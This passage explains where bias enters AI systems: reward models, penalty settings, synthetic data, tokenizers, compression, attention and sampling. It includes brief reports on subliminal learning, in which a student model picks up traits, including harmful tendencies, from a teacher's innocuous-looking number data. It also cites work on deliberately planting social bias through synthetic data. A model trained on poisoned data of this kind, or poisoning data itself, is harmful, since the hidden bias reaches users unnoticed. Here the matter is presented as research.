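Some developers have found alternatives to either filtering bluntly or not filtering at all. According to Stranisci and Hardmeier's survey, Meta's team labelled toxic text in the data for Llama 3 without removing it and used the labels later in development. The BigScience project, which built the multilingual model BLOOM, asked language communities to choose sites worth crawling, which addresses gaps in coverage before any filter runs. The developers of Dolma, an open dataset, checked how their toxicity classifier treated different dialects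 of English. This check takes little effort, but the survey found few other developers who had reported anything similar.

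## The training process: human feedback and synthetic examples

A pretrained model continues text. If a user types a question, the model may answer it or add more questions, because the web contains both patterns. To turn the model into an assistant, a developer usually fine-tunes it on example conversations (supervised fine-tuning) and then trains it on judgments of its answers. When people supply those judgments, the method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

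### Instructions and comparisons

RLHF begins with instructions to raters. The developer decides what raters should reward, such as helpfulness or safety, and what to do when the two conflict. If the developer tells raters to mark down offensive answers, each rater still has to decide what is offensive.

A model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a rater picks the better one. The dataset records only the choice, not whether the rater made it for the answer's accuracy, politeness or familiar dialect.

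*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) reports that the raters are typically crowd workers and that outsiders know little about who labelled most preference datasets. The raters' backgrounds can matter because people who don't speak African American Language (AAL) often perceive it as obscene or offensive, according to research the paper cites. A rater with that perception could faithfully follow the instruction about offensive answers and still penalise the dialect.

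### From choices to scores

People can't rate every answer a model produces during training, so the developer trains a reward model to predict their choices. It takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. The usual recipe relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B))

Here r_A and r_B are the scores of the two answers, and the prediction depends only on the difference between them. Equal scores predict an even split among raters. A lead of 1 for A predicts that 73% will pick it, and a lead of 2 predicts 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until these predictions fit the recorded choices.

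The formula gives each answer a single score, regardless of who is judging. Suppose 60% of raters always prefer A and 40% always prefer B. The reward model learns the same gap between their scores as it would if every rater picked A six times in ten. The rest of the training process therefore can't distinguish a consistent disagreement between two groups from a weak preference that everyone shares.

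Reward models also learn accidental patterns, for example that raters tend to choose longer answers. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) concludes that standard RLHF can magnify small quirks in the comparison data into preferences that raters don't hold.

Developers build a reward model from an existing language model, which influences the scores along with the raters. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) put 54 variants of questions like "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" to ten leading reward models and ranked possible answers by score. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma did so for words about relationships, such as "friends". In one pair from the same developer, with the same preference data, the highest-scoring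 answer was "Freedom" for the Llama version and "Love" for the Gemma version.

Christian and colleagues then trained their own reward models on both base models with identical settings, using between 13,000 and 106,000 comparisons. More comparisons narrowed the gap, but closing most of it took roughly 100,000. A third base model, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from the other two after 100,000. The test used one-word answers, which capture little of anyone's values, but it does show that two companies could give the same raters the same instructions and end up with different reward models.

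### Whose answers score highest

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models 493 survey questions with their possible answers, converted the models' scores into percentages, and compared those with the answers of 60 demographic groups in the United States. Some models matched the public much better than others, but the order of the groups, from best matched to worst, was mostly similar across models (an average rank correlation of 0.67). The models best matched people from the South and people with less formal education. They matched some religious groups and people at the political extremes less well.

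A close match doesn't prove that the reward model favours a group's opinions. A reward model that barely distinguishes between the answers will produce nearly even percentages, which will match whichever groups are most divided. Elle also gathered most of the data in 2024, on models that are now old, so the result may not apply to newer models.

Mire and colleagues tested 17 reward models for dialect bias on 1,843 prompts, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. They used software to convert all the texts from White Mainstream English into African American Language (AAL) and checked whether the reward models still scored the preferred answer higher. Accuracy fell for all 17, by four percentage points on average, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The reward model gave the higher score to a refusal in the original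 version, but to an answer that gave a PIN in the AAL version.

All 17 reward models also scored the converted answers lower than the originals, but results for human-written texts were mixed. On 2,365 human-written pairs, six models scored the mainstream version higher, nine scored the AAL version higher, and two showed no significant difference. AAL speakers had rated the software's conversions of social media posts at about 3 out of 5 for naturalness, so the models may have penalised awkward text as well as dialect in the converted answers. The human-written texts, however, were scored without prompts, which is an unusual way to use a reward model. The evidence is stronger for the loss of accuracy than for a general preference for mainstream English.

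### Written principles and AI raters

Human ratings are slow and expensive to collect, so developers now often have a language model make the comparisons. In Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022, a model picks which of two answers better fits a written list of principles, and its choices train the reward model.

The principles take over the role of the rating instructions, and the AI rater replaces the crowd. Even detailed rules, such as OpenAI's published Model Spec, need interpretation in particular cases, and an AI rater's interpretation depends on its training. Christian and colleagues found that the language models Llama and Gemma differ in the same way as the reward models built on them, so using either one as a rater probably brings its leanings into the comparisons. Individual raters' quirks partly cancel out in a crowd, but a single AI rater's quirks can affect every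 comparison in the same direction.

Instructions may not override such leanings. Elle found that telling reward models to answer as a member of a particular group, or describing the group in the prompt, barely improved their match with the group's opinions. But reward models are built to score answers, and a general-purpose model may follow such instructions better.

### How a 60/40 preference can become 98/2

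In the optimisation step, the developer trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. With no other constraint, the best solution would be to give the highest-scoring answer all the probability. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

average reward − β × KL(new model, starting model)

KL stands for Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, and β sets the strength of the penalty. For any prompt, the best solution is

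new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward / β)

where ∝ means "proportional to". (Some papers use β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a large β means a weak penalty.)

Suppose raters prefer style A to style B by 60 to 40, and the starting model uses each style half the time.

1. Under Bradley-Terry, the ratio 60/40 = 1.5 equals exp(r_A − r_B), so the reward gap is ln 1.5, about 0.405.
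2. The old probabilities are equal and cancel, so the new ratio of A to B is exp(0.405 / β).
3. With β = 1, the ratio is 1.5, and the new model uses the styles 60/40, the same as the raters' split.
4. With β = 0.1, the ratio is exp(4.05), about 58, and the split is about 98/2.

The raters' preferences are the same in steps 3 and 4. An engineer has picked a smaller β, perhaps because it improved the answers in some other way, and this has turned a modest majority into near-unanimity. The 98/2 model is heavily biased relative to the raters' preferences.

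The result also depends on the starting model. The last column below shows the same calculation for a model that uses style A only 20% of the time.

| β | Share of A, starting from 50% | Share of A, starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 69% | 36% |
| 0.2 | 88% | 65% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 94% |

With β = 1, which reproduced the raters' split exactly in the first case, the second model still uses A only 27% of the time. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) argues more generally that the penalty carries over the starting model's skew even if the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. In extreme cases, a minority's preference disappears, which the paper calls preference collapse. *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (2025) proposes splitting the penalty into two parts so that a developer can control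 variety and closeness to the starting model separately.

The calculation is idealised. It assumes that the reward model has learned the 60/40 split exactly, that the styles don't differ in any other way raters care about, and that training reaches the best solution. It also assumes that the model can give each answer any probability. In practice, training stops early, and the same weights produce every answer, so a change to one affects others. Some training recipes also leave out the penalty.

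Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, fine-tuned three models (GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4) towards one side of a cultural disagreement, such as individualism against collectivism, using everyday dilemmas in which both answers were reasonable. This isolated a single training influence, whereas earlier studies had mostly measured finished products, whose training combined many.

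With supervised fine-tuning, the models chose the trained side on nearly all new questions after a small fraction of the first pass through the training data, even on questions about work and family, which the data left out. The models also became worse at taking the other side when a prompt explicitly asked them to. In RLHF and a related method that needs no separate reward model, a weaker penalty made this problem worse.

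The trained models often could no longer identify which answer belonged to the opposing view, but this loss was at least partly reversible. A little extra training in identifying answers raised their success at taking either side on request from near zero to over 90%, and they largely kept the default from their earlier training. Most of these experiments used unanimous training data, so they did not test the 60/40 case.

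### Typical answers and the loss of variety

Raters also seem to share a preference for conventional answers. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) examined 6,874 pairs of answers that raters had judged equally correct. It measured how typical each answer was by the probability that two pretrained models assigned to its wording. Raters tended to score the more typical answer as more helpful. The estimated weight on typicality, α, was 0.57 with one model and 0.65 with the other, where zero would mean no effect.

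If the reward includes α times the logarithm of the old probability, the solution above changes. For answers that are otherwise equally good, it becomes

new probability ∝ (old probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α/β

Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, so common answers become more common. Suppose a starting model can write only two equally good stories about a doctor, one with a male doctor and one with a female doctor, and it writes the first 70% of the time. With α = 0.5 and β = 0.5, γ is 2, and the male doctor's share rises to 84%. With β = 0.1, γ is 6, and his share is over 99%. This could happen even if no rater preferred men as doctors, as long as raters preferred familiar stories and stories about male doctors were more familiar.

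In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured the loss of variety at each stage for Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released intermediate versions. They generated 16 answers to each prompt across 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning. The table gives the average change at each stage as a share of the variety in the pretrained model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

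| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | DPO | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62% | −4% | +4% | 38% |
| Instruct | −38% | −23% | −5% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | not used | not used | −7% | 93% |

Preference training, which is often blamed for loss of variety, accounts for little of it in the Think version. Most of the loss came earlier, when the model learned to imitate about 2.3 million worked answers written by just two other models. The Instruct version started from the fine-tuned Think model and then trained on answers from more sources, which restored some variety before preference training (DPO) removed more. RL-Zero skipped both imitation and preference training, learned mainly through reinforcement, and lost little variety. Karouzos and colleagues conclude that the mix of training data affects where in training variety disappears.

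The loss was especially large on contested questions. On PRISM, a collection of conversations that includes disputed topics, the Think version lost 78% of its variety, although its answers still contradicted one another fairly often. The positions in the Instruct version's answers also became more alike.

Some of the lost variety was not worth keeping. On one set of programming tasks, most of the loss came from eliminating wrong programs, and only 38% came from reduced variety among correct ones. In creative writing, the tuned models' stories were much more alike than the pretrained model's, but a judging model rated them better in more than 97% of comparisons.

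Training does not always make a model's answers less varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models give more varied answers than the people they are meant to imitate, and that fine-tuning can correct either too much or too little variety. Users can also recover some variety by changing the prompt. When asked to name a US state, models tend to repeat California and Texas. Zhang, Yu and colleagues instead asked for several answers with a probability for each, which in creative writing recovered about two thirds of the pretrained model's variety.

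### Examples written by other models

The two models that wrote Olmo 3's worked answers were teachers, the usual term for models whose outputs are used to train another model, the student. Synthetic examples are cheap, and a developer can generate them on any subject. The answers then reflect the teachers' judgments instead of those of an employee or crowd worker who might once have written them.

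*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, warns that a student model trained on a teacher model's text can exaggerate the teacher's social biases, because generated text over-represents the most common patterns in the teacher's data. *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks* (2025) traces inherited bias to three mismatches: the teacher's answers to questions about values can differ from those of the people it imitates, its examples can represent groups unevenly, and generated text differs from real text.

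A developer could in principle find biases of this kind by reading the examples or counting who appears in them, but a student model can also take on a trait from text that never mentions it. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026) summarises the version published in *Nature*.

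The researchers instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1, to have a favourite animal or tree, such as the owl, and had it generate data made up only of numbers. They then trained a student model on the numbers. The student mentioned the teacher's favourite in more than 60% of its answers, compared with 12% for a student whose teacher had no favourite. Training on computer code written by the teacher had a similar effect. In another test, a student trained on numbers from a teacher with harmful tendencies gave harmful answers, although the researchers had removed numbers with negative associations.

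One explanation is that a model uses the same weights for owls and for numbers, so an instruction to love owls slightly changes which numbers the teacher produces. If the student starts with the same weights and adjusts them to reproduce those numbers, the adjustment also moves it towards the teacher's other behaviour. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found that much of the signal can lie in how often each number appears. They replaced the teacher's numbers with random draws at the same frequencies, and the new data still produced 40–92% of the original effect in small Pythia models, but only 5–36% in another model family, OLMo.

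Researchers disagree about how robust subliminal learning is. Many of the experiments used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of the model's original weights. The add-on's rank limits how many independent ways it can change the model. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was strongest at intermediate ranks and disappeared when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the system prompt. One student model mentioned wolves in 97.9% of its answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, but in 0.9% when it was different.

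In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) dispute the conclusion about LoRA. They chose the best learning rate (the size of each training step) for each rank, and found that the effect was strongest at the lowest rank and weakened steadily as rank increased. After training on about 25,800 number sequences from a teacher that favoured cats, a student with a rank-1 add-on named the cat as its favourite animal 87% of the time, compared with 3% for a student that had trained all its weights. Other limits on how freely the student could change also strengthened the effect, as did more data. Tang and colleagues produced the effect without LoRA in a small model, so LoRA isn't essential, though it often makes the effect much stronger.

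The transfer of bias depends heavily on how similar the teacher and student are. Tang and colleagues counted a run as a success if the student gave the target animal a higher probability than any student in a comparison group without the biased teacher. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97% of runs succeeded, and the typical successful run raised the animal's probability by 35 percentage points. When they differed in both their initial weights and the order of their training data, 19% succeeded, and the typical rise was 0.8 points. The risk is therefore greatest when a developer trains a model on text from another version of the same model, a common practice.

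Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that the traits they studied were simple, and a favourite animal is very different from a social bias. *Subliminal Learning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) comes somewhat closer to social bias. It reports that preferences among faces passed from teacher to student through numbers, though the strength of the effect varied between models. Cho, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Hidden Threat in Synthetic Data* that someone could also deliberately plant a social bias using synthetic data that looks harmless.

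### Hostile and stereotyped answers

Developers adopted this kind of training partly to reduce bias. Ferrara (2023) described RLHF as a strategy for doing so. Christian and colleagues criticize what it leaves in place, but they accept, without measuring it, that RLHF is effective against harmful content.

The formula for the optimum helps explain why. Suppose 5% of a starting model's answers to a prompt are hostile, and raters prefer a polite answer 95 times out of 100. The reward gap is ln 19, about 2.94. With β = 1, training divides the odds of a hostile answer by 19, so the share of hostile answers falls from one in 20 to about one in 360. Most people would want abuse suppressed, but the same arithmetic suppresses a minority's style. A developer who weakens training to protect variety will also keep more of the hostile answers.

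Stereotypes are harder, because raters may not notice them or may find them natural. Elle tested the seven reward models on BBQ, a set of questions about people from different groups. One question describes a Christian and a Muslim running from the scene of a bombing and asks who planted the bomb. Unless the text says who did it, the correct answer is "unknown". Several reward models did well, including UltraRM, which usually scored the correct answer highest. Others tended to favour the stereotype, and one, Beaver, never scored "unknown" highest.

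Elle also used StereoSet, in which a reward model scores continuations of a sentence. After a sentence about an Arab man from the Middle East, one continuation describes him as a pacifist and another as probably a terrorist. The text doesn't determine which is correct. On this test, UltraRM consistently favoured the stereotype across demographic groups. A developer who had tested UltraRM only on BBQ would have had good reason to think that using it to train a model would reduce stereotyping, but might have found that it increased stereotyping when users asked for stories.

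## The model: architecture, training objective and sampling

Some researchers hold that bias comes only from data, which includes both web pages and raters' choices. On this view, the model is neutral and reproduces whatever its developer trains it on.

Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, gave a well-known statement of the view in June 2020. A program for sharpening blurry photographs had turned a recognisable Barack Obama into a white man with blue eyes, and the picture was circulating on Twitter. LeCun replied that "ML systems are biased when data is biased". He wrote that the program made everyone look white because its network had learned from mainly white faces, and that the same system trained on faces from Senegal would make everyone look African. Stinson (2025), in *Fuck the Algorithm*, recounts the exchange and argues against LeCun.

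The training faces were mainly white, but he says the program made everyone look white. His explanation shows why the program favored white faces, but not why it did so every time.

### The case for blaming the data

The view that bias comes from training data has a mathematical basis. Fernández de Caleya Vázquez and Garrido-Merchán (2024) point out in *A Taxonomy of the Biases of the Images* that training an image generator means finding the parameters that make a set of images most likely, so a skewed set can be expected to produce skewed pictures.

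The same reasoning applies to language models. The usual training objective is to minimise the average of −log q, where q is the probability that the model gave to the word that actually came next. Suppose that, after a certain sentence about a doctor, the next word in the training data is "he" 70% of the time and "she" 30%. A model that gives "he" the probability q has an average loss of

−0.7 log q − 0.3 log(1 − q)

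which is smallest at q = 0.7. A model that exaggerated the skew to 85% would have a higher loss, and one that always predicted "he" would have an infinite one. Perfect training would therefore copy the proportions in the data, without adding any bias or removing any.

Real models fall short of this because they have a finite number of weights and are trained on limited data. They therefore predict some things badly, and since the loss is an average, mistakes about rare cases add little to it. The model's design affects which mistakes it makes.

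*Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (2021), by Sara Hooker, then a researcher at Google, disputes the view that bias comes only from data. Hooker argues that a model can amplify the biases in its data and that some designs amplify them less than others. She also argues that repairing data is difficult. To rebalance a dataset, a developer must know in advance which characteristics cause the trouble, and must have labels for those characteristics and their proxies. Few developers of web-scale datasets have either. A better design might reduce the harm without such labels.

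### Same data, fewer weights

Compression is a fairly clean test of Hooker's claim because it changes the model but not the data. Developers compress models to make them cheaper to run, either by removing weights (pruning) or by storing each weight less precisely (quantization).

In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained an image classifier to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Blond women made up 14% of the training images and blond men only 0.85%. Removing 95% of the classifier's weights lowered its overall accuracy from 94.73% to 93.39%, a loss that many developers would accept. But the share of non-blond men wrongly labelled blond rose by about half, from 0.93% to roughly 1.4%, while the share of non-blond women wrongly labelled blond rose by only 6%, from 4.12% to roughly 4.4%.

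Hooker and colleagues conclude that compression sacrifices accuracy on rare cases to preserve the average. Their results by gender are more mixed. The classifier's failures to recognise blond hair rose by 40% for women and 8% for men, although it already missed 63% of blond men before compression. Total errors, which also include hair wrongly labelled blond, rose by about 25% for each gender. The results by age fit their conclusion better, since total errors rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

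Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) ran a similar test on generative models, rather than a classifier, in *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*. They quantized ten language models in five ways each and compared the answers before and after on 13 sets of questions about bias. Even where the overall bias score didn't change significantly, 13–14% of answers flipped on two of the sets and 21% on a third, which used conversations. Within a single model, bias could worsen by as much as 18.6% for one group and improve by as much as 14.1% for another.

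Answers were 3–11 times more likely to flip when the original model was uncertain than when it was confident, and storing weights in 4 bits caused 4–6 times as many flips as storing them in 8 bits. Rounding the weights seems to change the outcome when two answers were almost equally likely. This supports a modest version of Hooker's claim, that a model's design affects who bears its errors. It doesn't show that compression makes language models more biased overall, because the changes went in both directions about equally often.

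The direction is more consistent for languages. *UniComp* (2026) found that compression reduced performance more in other languages than in English. One compressed Llama model scored 99.9 on the comparison measure and 90.1 on the multilingual one. The gap was smaller for a Qwen model, and languages with little data did not consistently lose more than the rest.

### How a tokenizer divides languages

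Languages can be at a disadvantage before the model has done anything. A language model doesn't receive text as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into tokens from a fixed vocabulary, and most developers build that vocabulary by byte-pair encoding:

1. Write a large sample of text as bytes, the units in which computers store characters.
2. Find the pair of neighbouring units that occurs most often, and add it to the vocabulary as a single unit.
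3. Repeat until the vocabulary is full, often at 100,000 to 260,000 entries.

Common English words soon become single tokens. Words in a script that is rare in the sample go through few merges and stay in fragments. Shani, Reif and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Roots of Performance Disparity in Multilingual Language Models* that these words also start out longer in bytes. UTF-8, the standard way of storing text, uses one byte for an English letter, two for an Arabic one and three for a Chinese character. Devanagari, the script of Hindi, needs three bytes for each consonant and three more for each mark attached to it. "Hello" is therefore 5 bytes long, while the Hindi greeting *namaste* is 18.

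*The Indic Token Tax in 2026* (Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam, 2026) measures the result using 2,009 sentences that professionals had translated into the languages of India. It divides the number of tokens in each language by the number in English. Some of the ratios are below. Sarvam is an Indian company that builds models for Indian languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Sarvam-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
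| Hindi | 4.78 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Urdu | 4.36 | 1.66 | 1.53 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Mizo | 1.96 | 1.81 | 1.78 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

OpenAI's software library assigns the same tokenizer to GPT-4o and GPT-5. Arimbur and colleagues have a stake in the subject because they built a competing tokenizer, but they left it out of this comparison and published their token counts.

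Companies charge by the token, so costs differ by the same ratios. Arimbur and colleagues priced an imaginary customer-support service that handles 100,000 chats a month on GPT-4o. It would cost 56,640 rupees in English, 89,145 in Hindi and 283,601 in Odia. A model can also take in only a limited number of tokens at once, so an Odia speaker can give GPT-4o about a fifth as much text as an English speaker can.

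The script explains only part of this. Mizo uses the Latin alphabet but still needs nearly twice as many tokens as English on every tokenizer tested. *The Invisible Language Tax* (2026) cites earlier work showing that even some European languages need about 50% more. Designers can also neglect one group while helping another. Sarvam-1, an earlier Sarvam tokenizer, has a ratio of 1.14 for Hindi but 7.41 for Urdu, which is closely related to Hindi but uses the Arabic script.

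Tokenizers learn from text, but unequal amounts of text don't fully explain why some languages need more tokens than others. *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities* (2025) compared tokenizers built with equal amounts of data, equal vocabulary sizes and the same procedure, and found that languages still differed widely in how many tokens they needed. One likely reason is a rule that stops tokens from crossing spaces, which affects languages differently because some use more spaces than others to express the same content.

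### Whether more tokens mean worse answers

The effect on quality is harder to establish than the effect on cost. In *The Token Tax*, Lundin, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested language models on multiple-choice questions in 16 African languages. For each combination of ten models and five subjects, they plotted accuracy against the average number of tokens per word. All 50 fitted lines sloped downwards, and 12 of the slopes remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. In those 12, each extra token per word was associated with a drop in accuracy of 8 to 18.5 percentage points. But languages that need more tokens also tend to have less training data, and Lundin and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't separate the two effects.

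Meister, Altıntaş and Bosselut (2026), in *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models*, isolated the effect of the tokenizer by training their own models. They built or borrowed 54 tokenizers and trained a model of 1.27 billion weights with each, keeping the architecture, training texts and number of training tokens fixed. They then measured how well each model predicted text in 31 languages. Changing the tokenizer affected every language more than chance variation between training runs did, and it mattered most for languages with little training data. Leaving a language out of the tokenizer's training worsened the model's predictions in that language in every case they tested.

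Meister and colleagues tried the obvious remedy, giving languages with little data a larger share of the tokenizer's training text, but the models then predicted those languages worse. This may be because the extra vocabulary consisted of long, specific tokens that appeared too rarely for the models to learn how to use them. No tokenizer was best for every language, and 16 of the 54 were best for at least one.

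*Parity-Aware Byte-Pair Encoding* (2025) proposes a gentler remedy, which changes the merging rule to favour languages that the tokenizer compresses poorly. The change seems harmless: models trained this way did slightly better in 14 languages and slightly worse in 6, mostly within the margin of error. A fairer tokenizer can reduce what speakers of some languages pay, but there is much less reason to expect it to improve the answers they get.

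Shani and colleagues surveyed the wider literature and concluded that gaps between languages rarely reflect how difficult a language is to model. The gaps often shrink when researchers equalise how text is divided and encoded and how much of it the model sees. This supports Hooker's view that design matters, but it does not show that data matters less, because the amount of text is part of the data.

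### What a text encoder adds to an image model

The image model Stable Diffusion first passes the prompt through a text encoder taken from CLIP, a model that OpenAI had trained separately to match pictures with captions. The encoder turns the prompt into lists of numbers, which the image generator uses each time it removes some noise from the picture. The encoder's weights stay fixed while the generator is trained.

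If CLIP learned from captions in which engineers were usually men, its numbers for "engineer" may resemble those for "man". A generator trained on many gender-balanced pictures of engineers could learn to ignore the resemblance. But for a prompt its training data barely covers, such as an unusual job title, it has to rely on similar prompts, and the encoder determines which prompts count as similar. The generator can then produce a skew that isn't in its own training images.

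Seshadri and colleagues could not measure how much the encoder, CLIP, contributed to the skews they found in Stable Diffusion, because CLIP's training data isn't public. They used a different language model to find the training captions closest to their prompts, so that CLIP's associations wouldn't influence the comparison.

### Position in the input

Most language models are transformers, in which each token gathers information from other tokens through a step called attention. For token i, the model computes a score s for each token j that it can draw on and converts the scores into weights:

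weight on j = exp(s_ij) / Σ exp(s_ik), summed over every available token k

The attention weights add up to 1, so giving more to one part of the input leaves less for the rest. In chat models, a token can draw only on itself and earlier tokens, which gives the start of the input an advantage regardless of its content.

Suppose an input has four tokens and all the scores are equal. In the first layer, the fourth token takes a quarter of its information from each position. In the second layer it again weights all four positions equally, but by then the first token makes up half of the second token, a third of the third and a quarter of the fourth. The table shows where the fourth token's information originally came from.

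| | First token | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After one layer | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| After two layers | 52% | 27% | 15% | 6% |

In real models the scores are unequal, and each layer passes a token's own information directly to the next, which weakens the effect. Many models also encode positions in a way that favours nearby tokens, which gives the end of the input more influence. Together, the two tendencies can leave the middle with the least influence. A model that summarises 200 public comments may then give less weight to those that happen to fall in the middle.

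Choosing from a list raises a similar problem. Hua and colleagues cite several studies in which language models favoured particular answer labels, such as a certain letter, regardless of context, so they scored the full wording of each option instead of its label.

A model that favours certain positions in a list can produce bias between groups when the order of the list is related to group membership. Stinson calculated from United States census data that 6.8% of people who identified as Asian or Pacific Islander had a surname beginning with X, Y or Z, compared with 0.75% of those who identified as white. If an employer's software lists applicants alphabetically and the ranking model favours the top of the list, Asian applicants will be at a disadvantage even if the model has learned nothing about ethnicity.

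Something similar happened without AI in 2020, when school boards in the Toronto area assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian, waited an extra two weeks for lessons. Stinson remarks that fixing the "dataset" would have meant forcing people to change their surnames. With a ranking model, the employer could shuffle the list several times, have the model rank each version and average the rankings.

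### Temperature and the likeliest answer

Once a language model has computed its probabilities, a sampling rule picks the next token. The main setting is the temperature, T. The rule raises each probability to the power 1/T and then rescales the results so that they add up to 1:

new p = p^(1/T) / Σ p^(1/T)

If the model assigns "he" a probability of 70% and "she" 30% when referring to a doctor, sampling at T = 1 leaves these probabilities unchanged. At T = 0.5, the rule squares both, giving 0.49 and 0.09, which rescale to 84.5% and 15.5%. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 100%, so the model refers to almost every doctor as "he". Raising the temperature above 1 brings the probabilities closer together, to about 60% and 40% at T = 2.

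| Temperature | "he" | "she" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 60.4% | 39.6% |
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84.5% | 15.5% |
| Near 0 | 100% | 0% |

This is one way a majority in the training data can become all of the output. The models in the second and last rows have the same weights, and they could have learned the proportions in the training data perfectly.

Another common rule, top-p sampling, keeps the most likely tokens until their combined probability reaches a set threshold and discards the rest. If "he" has a probability of 70%, "she" 25% and "they" 5%, a threshold of 90% removes "they", so the model will never use it at that point, however many stories it writes.

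Lowering the temperature can favour a smaller group over a larger one, because temperature acts on the probability of each wording, not on the total for each group. This can happen when the model describes the larger group in many ways and the smaller group in only one. Suppose a model can open a story in four ways. One opening, with a probability of 40%, introduces a male doctor, and the other three, with 20% each, introduce a female doctor, so the doctor is a woman 60% of the time. At T = 0.5, the probability of a male doctor rises from 40% to 57%, and at a temperature near zero the doctor is almost always a man.

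Developers still have reasons to lower the temperature. A question about arithmetic has one right answer, and sampling unlikely tokens mostly adds errors. But using the same setting causes problems for requests that have many acceptable answers, and preference training has often narrowed the choice already. Temperature also affects tests of bias. Hua and colleagues always took the most likely token in their open-ended tests. This standard practice makes results repeatable but can't show how often the model would have given a different answer.

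### Guidance in image models

Image generators such as Stable Diffusion have a setting with a similar effect, called guidance. At each step of removing noise, the model makes one prediction with the prompt and one without it. It then exaggerates the difference between them, so that the picture matches the prompt more closely. In idealised form, s extra units of guidance give

guided probability ∝ p(picture | prompt) × [p(picture | prompt) / p(picture)]^s

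The term in brackets measures how much more likely a picture is with the prompt than without it. Suppose men appear in 70% of the model's pictures for "a doctor" and 50% of its pictures of people overall. The odds of a man start at 7 to 3, and each extra unit of weight on the term multiplies them by 7/3. Men's share rises to 84.5% with one extra unit and 92.7% with two.

One unit of guidance has the same effect as halving the temperature only if the model's pictures overall are split evenly between men and women. If men made up 80% of the model's pictures overall but 70% of its pictures for "a doctor", one extra unit of guidance would lower their share for that prompt to about 58%. Guidance exaggerates whatever distinguishes a prompt's pictures from the model's other pictures, so it doesn't always favor the majority.

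Real guidance differs from the calculation above because the model applies the formula to noisy, half-finished pictures at every step, and the combined effect is not the same as applying it once to finished pictures. The calculation also treats all pictures of men as equally typical of the prompt. In practice, guidance raises the probability of a man in a white coat with a stethoscope more than that of a man in a pullover, so its effect on gender depends partly on details such as clothing and equipment.

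Users commonly set Stable Diffusion's guidance scale to 7.5, where 1 means no extra guidance. With those 6.5 extra units, the formula would turn 70% into 99.8%. But women made up 10% of the engineers in the pictures that Seshadri and colleagues generated. The formula would give almost none if women were anywhere near half of the model's pictures overall, unless Seshadri and colleagues used unusually little guidance.

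### How much image models amplify

*Counting Worlds Branching Time Semantics for post-hoc Bias Mitigation in generative AI* (Buda, Primiero and colleagues, 2026) starts from the premise that generative systems are known to amplify the biases in their training data. The logic it proposes monitors a series of outputs and doesn't test that premise.

The measurements are less clear. As the first section explained, mismatched captions accounted for about two thirds of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues first found in Stable Diffusion. Leaving out captions with gender words lowered the average amplification from 12.57 points to 8.66, and choosing the most similar captions lowered it to 6.76. Neither correction alone explains the whole drop.

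They also used the training captions as prompts, generating ten pictures for each. Average amplification fell to 0.68 points, but many of those captions stated a gender, and the model drew the stated gender 98.4% of the time, which left little room for amplification. For captions that didn't state a gender, the average was 2.05 points. Both averages are small but statistically distinguishable from zero.

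Seshadri and colleagues call this a lower bound, and the arithmetic of guidance suggests that the true value may be much higher. Suppose 70 detailed captions each make a man 99% likely, and 30 others each make a woman 99% likely. The average share of men is 69.6%, and one extra unit of guidance raises it only to 70.0%, because the captions already nearly determine the gender. For a single vague prompt that makes a man 70% likely, the same extra unit raises the likelihood to 84.5%. Most people who want a picture of a doctor type something closer to the vague prompt than to a caption such as "Portrait of smiling young female mechanic".

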